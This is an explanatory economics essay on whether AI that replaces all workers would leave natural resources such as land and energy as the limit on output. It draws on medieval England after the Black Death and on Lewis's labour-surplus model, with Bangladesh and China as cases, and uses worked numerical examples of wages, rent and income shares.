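# If production no longer needs workers: the case for and against an economy limited by natural resources

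## What it means for labour to be unnecessary and for resources to be the limit

Economists divide the inputs used to make goods and services, called factors of production, into labour, capital and natural resources, including land. Capital means productive things that people can make more of, such as machines, buildings and computer chips. An input is the binding constraint when it is so scarce that using more of the others adds little output.

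In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, divides economic history by which input was scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and population grew until an additional person could produce only enough to survive. Afterwards, capital and technology grew much faster than the population, labour became the scarce input, and output and wages in the advanced countries rose about twentyfold. Korinek expects another change of this size if AI systems and robots come to do all paid work, because firms could then add labour by producing more of them.

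A resource-constrained economy is one in which natural resources, and not the number of workers, limit output (János Kornai (1979), in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, used the phrase differently, for socialist economies with chronic shortages). The argument that advanced AI leads to such an economy has four steps:

1. Machines become able to replace any worker.
2. The number of workers therefore stops limiting output.
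3. Capital multiplies until something that nobody can multiply, such as land or energy, runs short.
4. The owners of the scarce thing collect the income, and wages no longer support most people.

The technology in the first step is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. Authors differ on whether that includes physical work. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, defines AGI by cognitive tasks alone and treats robotics as a separate, slower development.

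### Output, wages and shares in a small economy

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. With labour L, capital K, land W and a level of technology A, it gives output Y as

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, where a + b + c = 1.

Because the exponents add up to one, doubling all three inputs doubles output. Doubling only one of them raises output by less.

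An invented economy has 100 workers, 100 units of equipment and 100 units of land, with exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A equal to 1. Its output is 100. One more worker would add about 0.6 to output. This is the marginal product of labour, where marginal product means the extra output from one more unit of an input. In a competitive market the marginal product sets the wage, since a firm that paid less would lose its workers to a rival. Workers therefore earn 0.6 each and 60 in total, so the labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers, is 60%. Owners of equipment receive 30 and landowners 10.

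Adding 100 machines that each do exactly what a worker does raises output to about 152, but the wage falls by a quarter, to 0.45, because twice as many workers (human and mechanical) share the same equipment and land. The 100 people together earn 45, which is 30% of output, and the owners of the machines earn another 45. If investors then double the equipment, the wage rises to 0.56. It remains 0.04 below its original level because there are still only 100 units of land.

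How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the price of one input falls 1% relative to another, and buyers then use 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. Inputs with an elasticity above one are gross substitutes, and those with an elasticity below one are gross complements. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), an earlier version of their survey, gives bicycle frames and wheels as the extreme case of complements. Their elasticity is zero because extra wheels are worthless without extra frames. Food is a milder case, and people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was much scarcer. Factory goods and handmade goods are substitutes, and factory goods took a growing share of spending as they became plentiful.

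The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly one, and this keeps each input's share of income equal to its exponent. Other values give very different economies. Suppose that workers of both sorts and equipment each grow a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, on the same 100 units of land:

| Elasticity between land and the other inputs | Output (at first 100) | Wage (at first 0.6) | Land's share of income (at first 10%) |
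|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 991 | 0.00006 | 99% |
| 1 | about 50,000 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 2 | about 82,000 | 0.54 | 0.4% |

Land stops growth only with the low elasticity. Output then can never exceed 1,000, however many machines people build, and landowners end up with nearly all of it. With an elasticity of one, the wage halves, though doubling A would restore it, and the owners of machines and equipment receive nine-tenths of the income. People's own wages are a negligible share of output in all three cases, including the one where each person earns almost as much as before.

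### Capital as the limit and natural resources as the limit

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between capital limiting output and natural resources limiting it. Either limit would hold wages down, but a shortage of capital tends to correct itself, because scarce equipment earns a high return and people therefore have a reason to build more of it.

In Epoch AI's essay, infrastructure could limit production first, and land and energy later. Computing capacity worldwide doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take very long, so AI workers could multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they need. Wages could fall sharply in that interval, but they could also recover, since AI workers would help build the missing infrastructure and speed up research. According to the essay, investment cannot expand land and energy, so they become the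 limit once technological progress slows. The essay expects a slowdown because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This calculation shows that progress must end at some time, but gives very little indication of when. The essay also offers a personal guess of a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, but no model in it produces these figures.

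A high price today is a poor guide to whether a shortage will last. Korinek gives the example of a leading Nvidia AI chip that cost around $60,000 in 2024. He was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years, because the price partly reflected a shortage of factories. The supply of land can't be expanded in the same way, although skyscrapers let builders use less of it. Energy and minerals fall between chips and land. Their supply is limited at any given time, but better extraction or nuclear fusion could increase it, so whether they count as fixed factors depends on the period in question.

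Owners of equipment profit from a shortage of it until competitors supply more, while landowners profit from a shortage of land for as long as it lasts.

### When a worker is not worth a living wage

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) distinguishes three conditions that people tend to confuse when they call labour unnecessary.

Labour-saving progress is new technology that lowers the demand for labour at given prices, so the market wage falls. A falling labour share is a weaker condition, because wages can keep rising while output rises faster.

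Machines are perfect substitutes for labour if adding enough of them could make up for the loss of every worker, whatever the machines cost. Let F(ℓ, m) be the output from an amount ℓ of labour and m of machines. The condition is that for every ℓ and m, there is some additional quantity of machines Δm such that F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).

Economic redundancy takes cost into account and has a strong and a weak form. Let c₀ be the subsistence cost, the income a person needs to stay alive, and measure machines in units that cost one each to use. Labour is strongly redundant if the Δm machines needed to replace ℓ workers cost less than keeping those workers alive (Δm < c₀ℓ). It is weakly redundant if the market wage, which equals the marginal product of labour, is below c₀. In a competitive economy, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy, but not the reverse, because the wage can fall below subsistence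 while some work remains that only people can do.

Korinek and Juelfs illustrate this with a worker who presses the "on" switch of the machines every morning. Without that worker the economy produces nothing, but if a thousand people can press the switch, only the first adds any output. Anyone who asked for more pay would lose the job to another, so competition drives the wage down to what an additional worker adds, which is close to zero. Labour as a whole can therefore be necessary without this protecting each worker's pay. The wage would recover if enough people stopped looking for work, for instance because the state paid them a more generous income. Under strong redundancy it would not, because the cost of a machine sets a ceiling on what any employer will pay.

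In 2022, Korinek and Juelfs described AI as "clearly nowhere near" able to do all human work, but that description is now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 the best model fully automated 15.8% of the freelance projects in a benchmark called the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% for the best system at the benchmark's release. *What work can robots do?* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that about 80% of all tasks by working time are exposed to robots or language models.

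Machines may be able to do a task long before they can do it cheaply, and Korinek and Juelfs calculate how long that gap might last. Suppose that a machine substitute for one unit of labour costs $1 billion in its most expensive use, that subsistence costs $1,000, and that the machine's cost halves every two years. To match the cost of subsistence, the machine has to become a million times cheaper, which takes about 20 halvings, or 40 years. The starting price matters much less than the speed of the halving. A machine ten times as expensive would delay the date by less than seven years, but if each halving took four years, the wait would be 80 years.

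Two years is roughly the historical pace for computer chips, but robots have been much slower. They can compete with human labour on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks, and at past rates of price decline Anthropic expects that figure to take 40 years to reach 10%. The subsistence cost can also change. Cheaper production would lower it, so wages could fall further before labour became redundant. If demand from machines raised the price of land and energy, food would cost more and the subsistence cost would rise.

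### Where the critics disagree

Some critics deny that machines can replace every worker. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movements that are easy for people are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, meaning work that must expand without limit or become ever more valuable for output to grow without limit. The paper assumes that some of this work is physical. If automating one essential physical task would take infinite computing capacity, people stay necessary however much capacity there is. If capacity has a ceiling, a very large but finite requirement can be enough to keep people necessary. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies verification as the lasting bottleneck, so that even when AI does 99% of the work, the human checking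 of the rest holds back growth. Other critics point to jobs that customers will want a person to do, whatever machines can offer.

Korinek and Juelfs answer that no physical or economic law puts any ability beyond the reach of machines. They are right, but this leaves open how long machines will take to master the hard tasks. The worker at the switch is a more difficult case for these critics, because a task that only people can do supports wages only if the amount of human work in it grows with output. That might be true of checking, but it is not true of pressing a switch.

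In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith grants that AI may become better than people at everything but doubts that human labour would lose its value. He argues from comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least value elsewhere. Suppose a unit of compute (computing capacity) can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the compute for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so it goes to engineering and the person keeps the medical job. As long as compute is scarce, an extra worker still adds something worth paying for.

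Epoch AI and Korinek both reply that comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade but doesn't set a lower limit on wages. Smith accepts much of this. His argument holds if the limit falls on AI alone, as a shortage of chips does. But people also need energy and land, and if those are the limit, the owners of AI could outbid them for both. Smith thinks the chip limit is more realistic, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He still wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

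Trammell and Korinek accept that machines may replace labour but doubt that natural resources will stop growth soon. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, so they should remain available to anyone with the energy to mine and refine them. Natural resources also still account for only a small share of income. Even so, Trammell and Korinek call it optimistic to assume that resources will not slow growth at all, and their main calculations use the Cobb-Douglas case, in which land slows growth without ending it.

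The least secure step is the claim that the income then goes to the owners of the scarce thing, because scarcity alone does not determine anyone's share. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell described Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. The number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold, but the share of the economy that goes to computing has shrunk. The share that goes to owners of machines could shrink too if people ran out of uses for what the machines make, though Trammell expects new products to prevent that. Governments could also tax the income and redistribute it, and Korinek argues that a small share of fast-growing output would be enough to compensate workers. Patents and copyright can create scarcity by letting their holders charge for ideas that anyone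 could copy at almost no cost, so some of the largest incomes might go to people who own neither land nor energy.

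## England before 1800: many workers and fixed land

In England before the Industrial Revolution, the number of workers rose and fell while the amount of land hardly changed. Historians have estimated wages and population from the thirteenth century onwards, so we can compare those estimates with the last two steps of the argument, that a fixed resource runs short and that its owners then collect the income. The first two steps do not apply, because nothing could replace the workers.

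### Population growth and rent

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, described the population mechanism in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). In his example, a country grows just enough food to keep seven million people in comfort. The population then grows to eight million, who must share the same food. More labourers compete for work, so wages fall while food prices rise. Poor people put off marriage and struggle to bring up children, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more hands and clear new ground, until there is enough food for the population to grow again. In this account, higher living standards never last because they lead to population growth. Wages cannot stay below the cost of subsistence either, because deaths then outnumber births and the smaller workforce earns more.

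Malthus's friend David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), worked out what landowners gain from this. He used the word rent only for the payment for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil", so the extra a tenant pays for good barns and drains is a return on capital. Ricardo supposed three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels) from the same capital and labour, after the labourers are fed.

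1. While the population is small, farmers use only the best land. There is plenty of it, so nobody pays rent.
2. The population grows, and some farmers have to use the second grade. A farmer can now get 90 quarters there without paying rent, and so will pay up to 10 quarters for the use of the best land.
3. Further growth brings the third grade into use. Rent rises to 20 quarters on the best land and begins at 10 on the second grade.

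Every farmer is now left with 80 quarters, and the landlords collect 30 without having done anything to the land. Rent can arise even when all land is equally good. If a tenant's first £1,000 of capital produces 100 quarters and a second £1,000 on the same farm adds only 85, the landlord can charge the difference of 15. Ricardo argued that high corn prices cause rent, rather than the other way round. The price depends on the cost of growing the most expensive corn that people still need, so corn would be no cheaper if every landlord gave up their rent.

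Malthus, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Progress of Rent* (1815), compared the soil to many machines of very unequal power. Manufacturers can copy their best machine until it replaces the worse ones, but farmers cannot copy their best field. Ricardo added that if rent were a benefit to society, people should want each year's new machinery to be less efficient than the old, since the owners of the old machines could then charge rent too.

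### A worked example

Suppose output equals labour^0.6 × land^0.4, and there are always 100 units of land. Workers again earn their marginal product, and landowners receive the rest as rent.

| Workers | Output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 40 |
| 200 | 152 | 0.45 | 91 | 61 |
| 60 | 74 | 0.74 | 44 | 29 |

Doubling the workforce cuts the wage by about 24% and raises total rent by about 52%. Losing 40% of the workers raises the wage by about 23% and cuts rent by about 26%. A Cobb-Douglas function keeps the labour share constant, here at 60%, so landowners gain from a larger workforce only because output rises.

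### The Black Death as a test

The Black Death, an epidemic of bubonic plague, reached England in June 1348. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) put the death rate there at about 55% and consider the differences in death rates between places largely random. The plague killed people but left land, buildings and tools intact, so it is about as close as history comes to an experiment on the size of the workforce.

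Estimates of the longer population decline vary. Clark (2007), in *The long march of history*, found support for a peak of nearly 6 million people around 1300. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that repeated plagues had halved the population by 1450, while Munro (2012) estimates a fall of perhaps 40% or more by the later fifteenth century.

Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s and estimate that wages rose by about 0.7% for each 1% fall in population, against 0.4% in the example. Halving the workforce would therefore raise the wage by about 62%, rather than 32%. Landowners may still have received less than 70% of all income. If land and labour are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.66, the same wage response is consistent with a land share of 46%.

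They left out the 1350s because lords were trying to hold wages down. In 1351 the Statute of Labourers capped wages at their pre-plague level. Bailey (2023), in *The regulation of the rural market in waged labour in fourteenth-century England*, studied 1,445 sessions of manorial courts and concluded that labour laws on this scale were new. The laws may have delayed the rise in wages for some years, but by the 1360s wages had risen strongly.

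The rise lasted for more than a century. *Before the Dawn* (Clark and McComb, 2021) gives an index of farm workers' real day wages, with the 1830s set to 100. The index averages 120 for 1350–99 and 153 for 1450–99. The population then recovered, and the index fell to 103 in the later sixteenth century and 83 in 1600–49. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, England's population and wage were back to almost exactly their 1300 levels by 1630. If technology had improved much in those three centuries, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more, so they conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600. Their calculation relies on employers having paid workers their marginal product, which is a strong assumption for a society with serfs and wage laws. Only a gap between pay and marginal product that changed over time would affect the result, though.

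Other historians doubt that day wages show how well people lived. Broadberry, Campbell and their colleagues estimate that income per person nearly tripled between 1300 and 1800, which would mean that England escaped Malthus's mechanism early. Their estimate fits the wage record only if medieval labourers worked few days, and Humphries and Weisdorf put the working year at about 100 days in 1360 and nearly 350 by 1850. Clark and McComb tested this by looking at how much less cash some employers paid when they also provided meals. A labourer who worked 100 days a year had to live for 3.65 days on each day's pay, so a day's food could cost at most 27% of a day's wage. From 1350 to 1602 food averaged 41% of the wage, almost the same as in 1834, when people worked at least 300 days. This is strong evidence against a 100-day year in the fifteenth century, for which they have about 150 observations,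 but weaker evidence for 1350–99, for which they have only eight.

In *It's not just about the money*, Claridge (2023) questions the wage rise itself, because historians have concentrated on certain kinds of workers and calculated wages inconsistently. Many employers paid partly in grain, which a series of cash wages leaves out. Jedwab and colleagues add that the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe and call the evidence for Malthus's model mixed. A smaller population also means smaller markets and less specialisation, which would have reduced some of the gain from more land per person.

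Landlords' losses are harder to measure. After the plague they competed for scarce workers, and serfdom collapsed. Many also leased out land they had farmed themselves, though Munro argues that the fall in population cannot fully explain this. Bailey (2026), in *Extreme weather and economic crisis in the 1430s in England*, found that the market for customary land, which peasants held from a lord under local rules, slumped only in the 1430s and stayed depressed for three decades. To attract tenants, lords accepted money rents in place of labour services and let families hold land for life or pass it on. But the slump began with a run of freezing winters, three very poor harvests in 1437–39 and new outbreaks of disease. The evidence on rents is therefore consistent with the direction of change Ricardo predicted, but it doesn't show how much the shortage of workers contributed. Custom also fixed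 part of what tenants owed, so these payments were never rent in Ricardo's strict sense.

### How England escaped the limit

Productivity began to grow around 1600. In Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest model, which includes only land and labour, it grew by 4% per decade until 1810. Each 1% of population growth lowered wages by 0.7%, so population growth of about 5.7% per decade was enough to cancel the gain. The population grew faster than that in the later eighteenth century, and real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was rising. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains, and economists who worry about automation have returned to this idea. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation mainly to population growth. The economic historian Robert Allen agrees that population growth was necessary for it, but thinks slow investment also contributed.

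Ricardo expected better farming to bring only temporary relief. If better manure made the third grade of land unnecessary, total rent in his example would fall from 30 quarters to 10. Profits and wages would then rise, the population would grow, and farmers would need the third grade again. He was right about the direction, but the process was very slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so England needed more than a century to recover half of the population lost to a plague. Modest progress could therefore keep wages well above subsistence for centuries. If progress stopped, however, the population would keep growing until wages had fallen again.

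Coal reduced the amount of land that production needed. Wood for fuel came from woodland that could have grown food, and horses needed pasture and fodder. Steam engines ran on coal, and mining it took up little of the surface. When Bouscasse and colleagues allow for investment and for the declining importance of land, their estimate of productivity growth after 1810 is 5% per decade, compared with 19% in their simpler model. Much of the apparent faster progress in the simpler model was thus due to more capital and less dependence on land. They infer the declining importance of land from rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew very quickly. Imported food would also have held rents down, so rents alone can't separate the effect of coal from the effect of trade.

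A resource limit can therefore end when people find a substitute. England replaced a limited yearly supply of wood with a large stock of coal that it could use up. Ricardo refused to call payments to mine owners rent, because they pay for the coal that miners remove, whereas a field can grow another crop next year.

Trade let England use land in other countries. Cotton, grown largely by enslaved people in the Americas, replaced wool and flax that would have needed English fields, and imported grain later replaced grain grown in England. In Ricardo's example, importing enough grain to make the third grade of land unnecessary would cut rent by two-thirds, just as better manure would. He observed that wealth grows fastest where land is fertile and imports are least restricted, and that rent rises slowly in such places. Trade can relieve one country's land shortage while others have land to spare,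 but it can't relieve a shortage across the whole world.

### How far the comparison with machines holds

English history supports the claim that a fixed resource can keep wages low for centuries, but it gives less support to the claim that wages stop being most people's income. In the worked example, doubling the workforce lowered each worker's pay but raised total wages from 60 to 91, all of which went to the workers. If the additional workers were machines, their wages would go to their owners.

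Cheap machines that could do the same work as people would also remove the floor under wages. Labour in England before 1800 was abundant and cheap, as it still is in some poor countries, but landlords needed it, so when hunger or disease reduced the number of workers, the survivors could demand higher pay. They could not do so if machines could replace the missing workers. Low wages would not reduce the number of machines either. Owners would keep building them as long as each earned more than it cost, even if wages had fallen below what a person needs to live.

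Machines can also multiply much faster than people. After the plague, the English population took more than two and a half centuries to return to its level of 1300. Productivity outgrew population in England partly because people multiply so slowly, and an economy whose workers are made in factories might not have this advantage. Productivity might also grow much faster than 4% per decade in such an economy, and we can't tell from English history whether productivity or the number of machines would grow faster.

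## Labour-surplus developing economies: low wages where land and capital are scarce

Many poor countries in the twentieth century had too little land for their workers, as England did before 1800. They also had too little capital, but unlike England they could import modern machinery and sell goods to much richer countries. Their history is therefore a better guide than England's to what happens to wages when capital grows quickly alongside a very large number of low-paid workers.

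### Lewis's model

W. Arthur Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), the standard account of labour-surplus economies, divides a poor economy into two parts. The capitalist sector consists of factories, mines and plantations that hire workers and use equipment to make a profit. Everyone else belongs to the subsistence sector, where peasants, street traders and casual labourers work with almost no equipment.

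The subsistence sector has more people than it needs. Five members of a family may work a plot on which three could grow just as much if they worked harder. Lewis saw the same surplus among dockers, market traders and domestic servants, and the servants made up 16% of the population of Barbados. The marginal product of such workers is close to zero, but they don't starve, because farming families share what they grow and custom obliges employers to keep people on. A member of a farming family therefore receives the farm's average output per person, which is much more than they add to it.

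Factory wages can't fall below what the average person consumes on the farm, because people won't leave home for a job that pays less. Lewis put factory pay at 30% or more above farm earnings, partly because towns are expensive and partly because factory work is more regimented. At that wage, more people want jobs than employers can hire, which is what he meant by an unlimited supply of labour. He thought this described Egypt, India and Jamaica, but not the parts of Africa and Latin America where male workers were scarce.

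Employers hire until the last worker adds only as much to output as the wage, and they keep the surplus the others produce. If they spend it on more equipment, they can hire more people the next year at the same wage and make a larger profit. Lewis believed nearly all saving came from profits, and he used this to explain how a country that saves 4 or 5% of its income comes to save 12 to 15%.

The process ends when capital has caught up with the population and no surplus workers remain. After this turning point, employers have to compete for workers and wages rise. Lewis expected economies to reach it because jobs can grow faster than the population. If a country must invest 3% of its income to create 1% more jobs, investing 12% creates 4% more jobs a year, and few populations grow that fast.

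### Who gains before the turning point

A hypothetical country has 100 workers and uses sacks of grain as its unit of value. Its farms can grow 100 sacks a year with 60 workers, and additional workers add nothing. At the start, 90 people live on the farms and 10 work in factories. Landlords own the land and leave each farm worker one sack, the customary minimum. A factory worker uses equipment that cost 5 sacks, makes goods worth 2.3 sacks and earns 1.3, which leaves a profit of one sack. The factory owners reinvest all their profit, so the number of factory jobs grows by 20% a year.

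| | Factory workers | Income of all workers | Profits | Rent | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 103 | 10 | 10 | 123 |
| After about 4 years | 20 | 106 | 20 | 20 | 146 |
| After about 8 years | 40 | 112 | 40 | 40 | 192 |

Output rises by 69 sacks. Workers receive only 9 of them, because 30 people have moved to jobs that pay 0.3 sacks more. Factory owners receive 30 sacks and landlords another 30. The landlords gain because fewer people eat from the same fields. No worker is poorer, but the labour share falls from 84% to 58%.

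The farms now need all 60 of their workers. Suppose each further departure would reduce the harvest by 1.5 sacks of grain. Landlords would pay up to 1.5 sacks to keep a worker, so the factories have to offer about 1.95 to keep their wage 30% higher. Output is still 192, but workers' total income rises from 112 to 168, while profits fall to 14 and rent to 10. In a real economy these changes would take years, but their direction would be the same.

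The result depends heavily on who owns the land. If the farming families owned it, they would share all 100 sacks, and each person's portion would grow from 1.1 to 1.7 sacks as others left. The factory wage would have to rise to about 2.2 sacks, which would leave almost no profit to reinvest. Workers would gain from the start, but the factories would stop expanding by about the time the surplus of workers ran out.

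Lewis argued that the expansion of the capitalist sector might stop early if wages rise, for example because food becomes more expensive, farms become more productive, or factory workers come to expect a better life. Capitalists therefore have an interest in keeping farmers poor, and Lewis accused every imperial power in Africa of doing so by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes that drove people into paid work. In Japan, farm productivity doubled between 1880 and 1910, but higher rents and taxes took much of the gain from farmers and so held down industrial wages too.

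Trade and foreign investment can also delay the turning point. Once wages rise in one country, its capitalists can invest in another that still has surplus workers.

Natural resources play a smaller part in the model. Lewis called capital and natural resources "the real bottlenecks to expansion", since a country with money can train the skilled workers it lacks. He was less worried than Ricardo about rising rents because he thought Malthus and Ricardo had badly underestimated progress in farming.

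### Bangladesh

Bangladesh is close to the model's starting point. About 170 million people live in an area a little larger than Greece, with about 0.05 hectares of arable land per person. Modern workplaces were rare until recently. *Getting Income Shares Right* (Gollin 2002) cites figures from around 1990 in which 75 to 80% of manufacturing workers in Bangladesh, Ghana and Nigeria were self-employed, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States.

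Bangladesh's capitalist sector grew mainly through clothing. In 1979 a local company, Desh, sent about 130 people to train with Daewoo, a South Korean company that wanted a way around import quotas on Korean clothes. The industry now employs about four million people and earns more than four-fifths of the country's income from goods exports. Most of its early recruits were women who had not worked for wages before, a group that Lewis had counted as part of the labour reserve.

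Garment workers' pay in Bangladesh has risen slowly. The legal minimum for the lowest grade was 5,300 taka a month at the end of 2013 and 12,500 taka, about $113, from December 2023. Prices rose by roughly 85% over that decade, so the minimum bought about a quarter more, while the country's output per person grew by more than half. The legal minimum is an imperfect measure of what workers earn, and it rose after strikes and after the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building, which killed more than 1,100 people. Still, Lewis would have predicted that wages would grow much more slowly than output.

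Inequality has also grown. The Gini coefficient for income runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. In the government's household surveys, it rose from about 0.45 in 2000 to 0.50 in 2022, while the official poverty rate fell from 49% to 19%. The same would happen in the invented country, because owners gain most of the new income while some workers move to better jobs. Bangladeshis working abroad also send home more than $20 billion a year, so the factories are not the only reason poverty fell.

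Lewis's discussion of sugar suggests why better methods may not raise pay in an export industry. Sugar output per acre had roughly trebled in 75 years, but sugar workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks. Their wages depended on what they could earn by growing food, which had hardly changed, so the gain went to foreign buyers as cheaper sugar. Garment workers face a similar problem as long as buyers can turn to other countries with equally cheap labour. By this reasoning, more productive food farming would raise garment workers' wages more than better sewing machines would.

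### Countries that passed the turning point

South Korea was as poor as many African countries around 1960. Few people doubt that it has since run out of surplus labour, but economists disagree about when. John Fei and Gustav Ranis, who extended Lewis's model, dated the turning point to the late 1960s, while the Korean economist Moo-ki Bai dated it to the mid-1970s.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Fei and Ranis distinguished the point when the loss of workers begins to reduce farm output from the later point when a farm worker's marginal product reaches the wage. Many years can pass between the two, and unskilled wages may start to rise at either point, or earlier if food prices rise.

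The question has been debated more actively in China, because the answer affected forecasts of factory wages worldwide. In 2004 the Chinese labour ministry reported that the monthly pay of migrant workers in the Pearl River Delta, the country's main export region, had risen by only 68 yuan in twelve years. Employers there had begun to complain of labour shortages. China's statistics bureau then recorded a rise in migrants' average monthly pay from 1,417 yuan in 2009 to 2,609 yuan in 2013, or about 60% after inflation.

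The economist Cai Fang concluded that China had reached the turning point around 2004. Mitali Das and Papa N'Diaye of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2013 that China would reach it between 2020 and 2025. Both views can explain the shortages. China's household registration system denies many public services to rural people who move to the cities, so factories can run short of workers while villages still have too many. Other policies also contributed. The government abolished the agricultural tax in 2006, which raised what people could earn by staying on the farm, and provinces increased their minimum wages.

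The date therefore remains uncertain, but the general pattern is clear. Wages in China's export factories barely moved during more than a decade of very fast growth, then rose quickly. This is good evidence that a large reserve of workers can hold wages down while capital multiplies, and that the reserve can run out.

### Is it the worker or the place?

Comparing similar workers in two countries helps to show whether wages are low in poor countries because workers there are less skilled or because they lack land and equipment. *The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2019) does this with data on immigrants in the United States and workers in their 42 home countries. If people could move freely, pay for similar workers would differ by little more than the cost of moving, so any gap beyond that measures the barriers to migration. Because migrants may be more able than those who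 stay behind, the study uses theory and evidence about who migrates to set a lower limit on these barriers. For low-skilled men, the barriers are equivalent to a pay gap of more than $13,700 a year on average, about ten times the annual minimum wage for Bangladeshi garment workers.

Most of a low-skilled worker's wage therefore depends on where they work. The comparison can't show which feature of the place matters, because the United States has more farmland per person than most of these countries, as well as more capital, better technology and different institutions.

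### How much of the income goes to workers

Low wages need not mean a low labour share. Poor countries long appeared to have lower labour shares, because dividing employees' pay by national income usually gives them a lower figure. The calculation gives 5% for Ghana and 77% for Ukraine. Gollin traced this pattern to national accounts, which record the whole income of self-employed farmers, shopkeepers and craftsmen as business profit.

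He tried three corrections: counting all the income of unincorporated businesses as labour income, dividing it between labour and capital in the same proportions as in the rest of the economy, and assuming that self-employed people earn as much as the average employee. All three give most countries a labour share between 65% and 80%. He also checked whether the large farm sectors of poor countries could explain the original differences, by recalculating the shares of 41 countries as if each had the American mix of industries. Most of the shares changed little.

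| Country and year | Employees' pay only | All self-employed income counted as labour | Self-employed income divided like the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi, 1986 | 20% | 91% | 73% |
| India, 1980 | 69% | 84% | 83% |
| South Korea, 1991 | 47% | 77% | 70% |
| Japan, 1992 | 56% | 73% | 69% |
| Netherlands, 1992 | 53% | 72% | 68% |
| United States, 1992 | 60% | 77% | 74% |

The column that counts everything as labour overstates labour's share, because part of a peasant's income is a return on land and animals. Even so, workers in Burundi and India did not receive a noticeably smaller share of national income than workers in the Netherlands. They were poor because national income was small and many people shared it.

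In Lewis's model, the labour share falls for as long as the labour surplus lasts. Gollin's results fit a strict reading of the model poorly, since he found no link between the corrected labour share and income per person, although the estimates vary more among poor countries. Changes over time fit somewhat better. Van Treeck (2020) collected data on about 90 developing countries from 1990 to 2011 and found evidence of falling labour shares. However, labour shares also fell in richer countries, which had no surplus of farm workers, so Lewis's mechanism can't be the only cause.

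### Is capital the missing input?

If poor countries had low wages mainly because capital was scarce, each additional machine there should earn a very high return. Caselli and Feyrer (2006), in *The Marginal Product of Capital*, tested this on 53 countries whose capital per worker varies by a factor of 100. They calculated the return by dividing capital income by the value of the capital stock.

A hypothetical example shows how much the estimated return on capital depends on the method. A country produces 100, pays 60 to labour, and has machines and buildings worth 150. Dividing the other 40 by 150 gives a return of 27%. But if half of that 40 goes to the owners of land and minerals, the return on machines and buildings is only 13%. If machines and buildings also cost 1.7 times as much, relative to other goods, as the calculation assumed, the return is 8%.

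In the real data, the simple method gave an average return of 27% in poor countries and 11% in rich ones. Removing the income from natural resources reduced these to 12% and 7.5%. Correcting also for the high relative price of capital goods in poor countries brought them to 7% and 8%, so an investor would have gained nothing by moving money to the poor countries. Caselli and Feyrer attribute about half of the difference in capital per worker to skills, other complementary inputs and efficiency, and the rest to the high price of capital goods in poor countries and the smaller share of income that these goods earn there.

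If this is right, much of what looks like profit in poor countries is payment for land and minerals, which supports the claim that owners of fixed factors do well where labour is plentiful. But it also means that adding capital alone would not raise wages very much, because the capital would be no more productive there than elsewhere.

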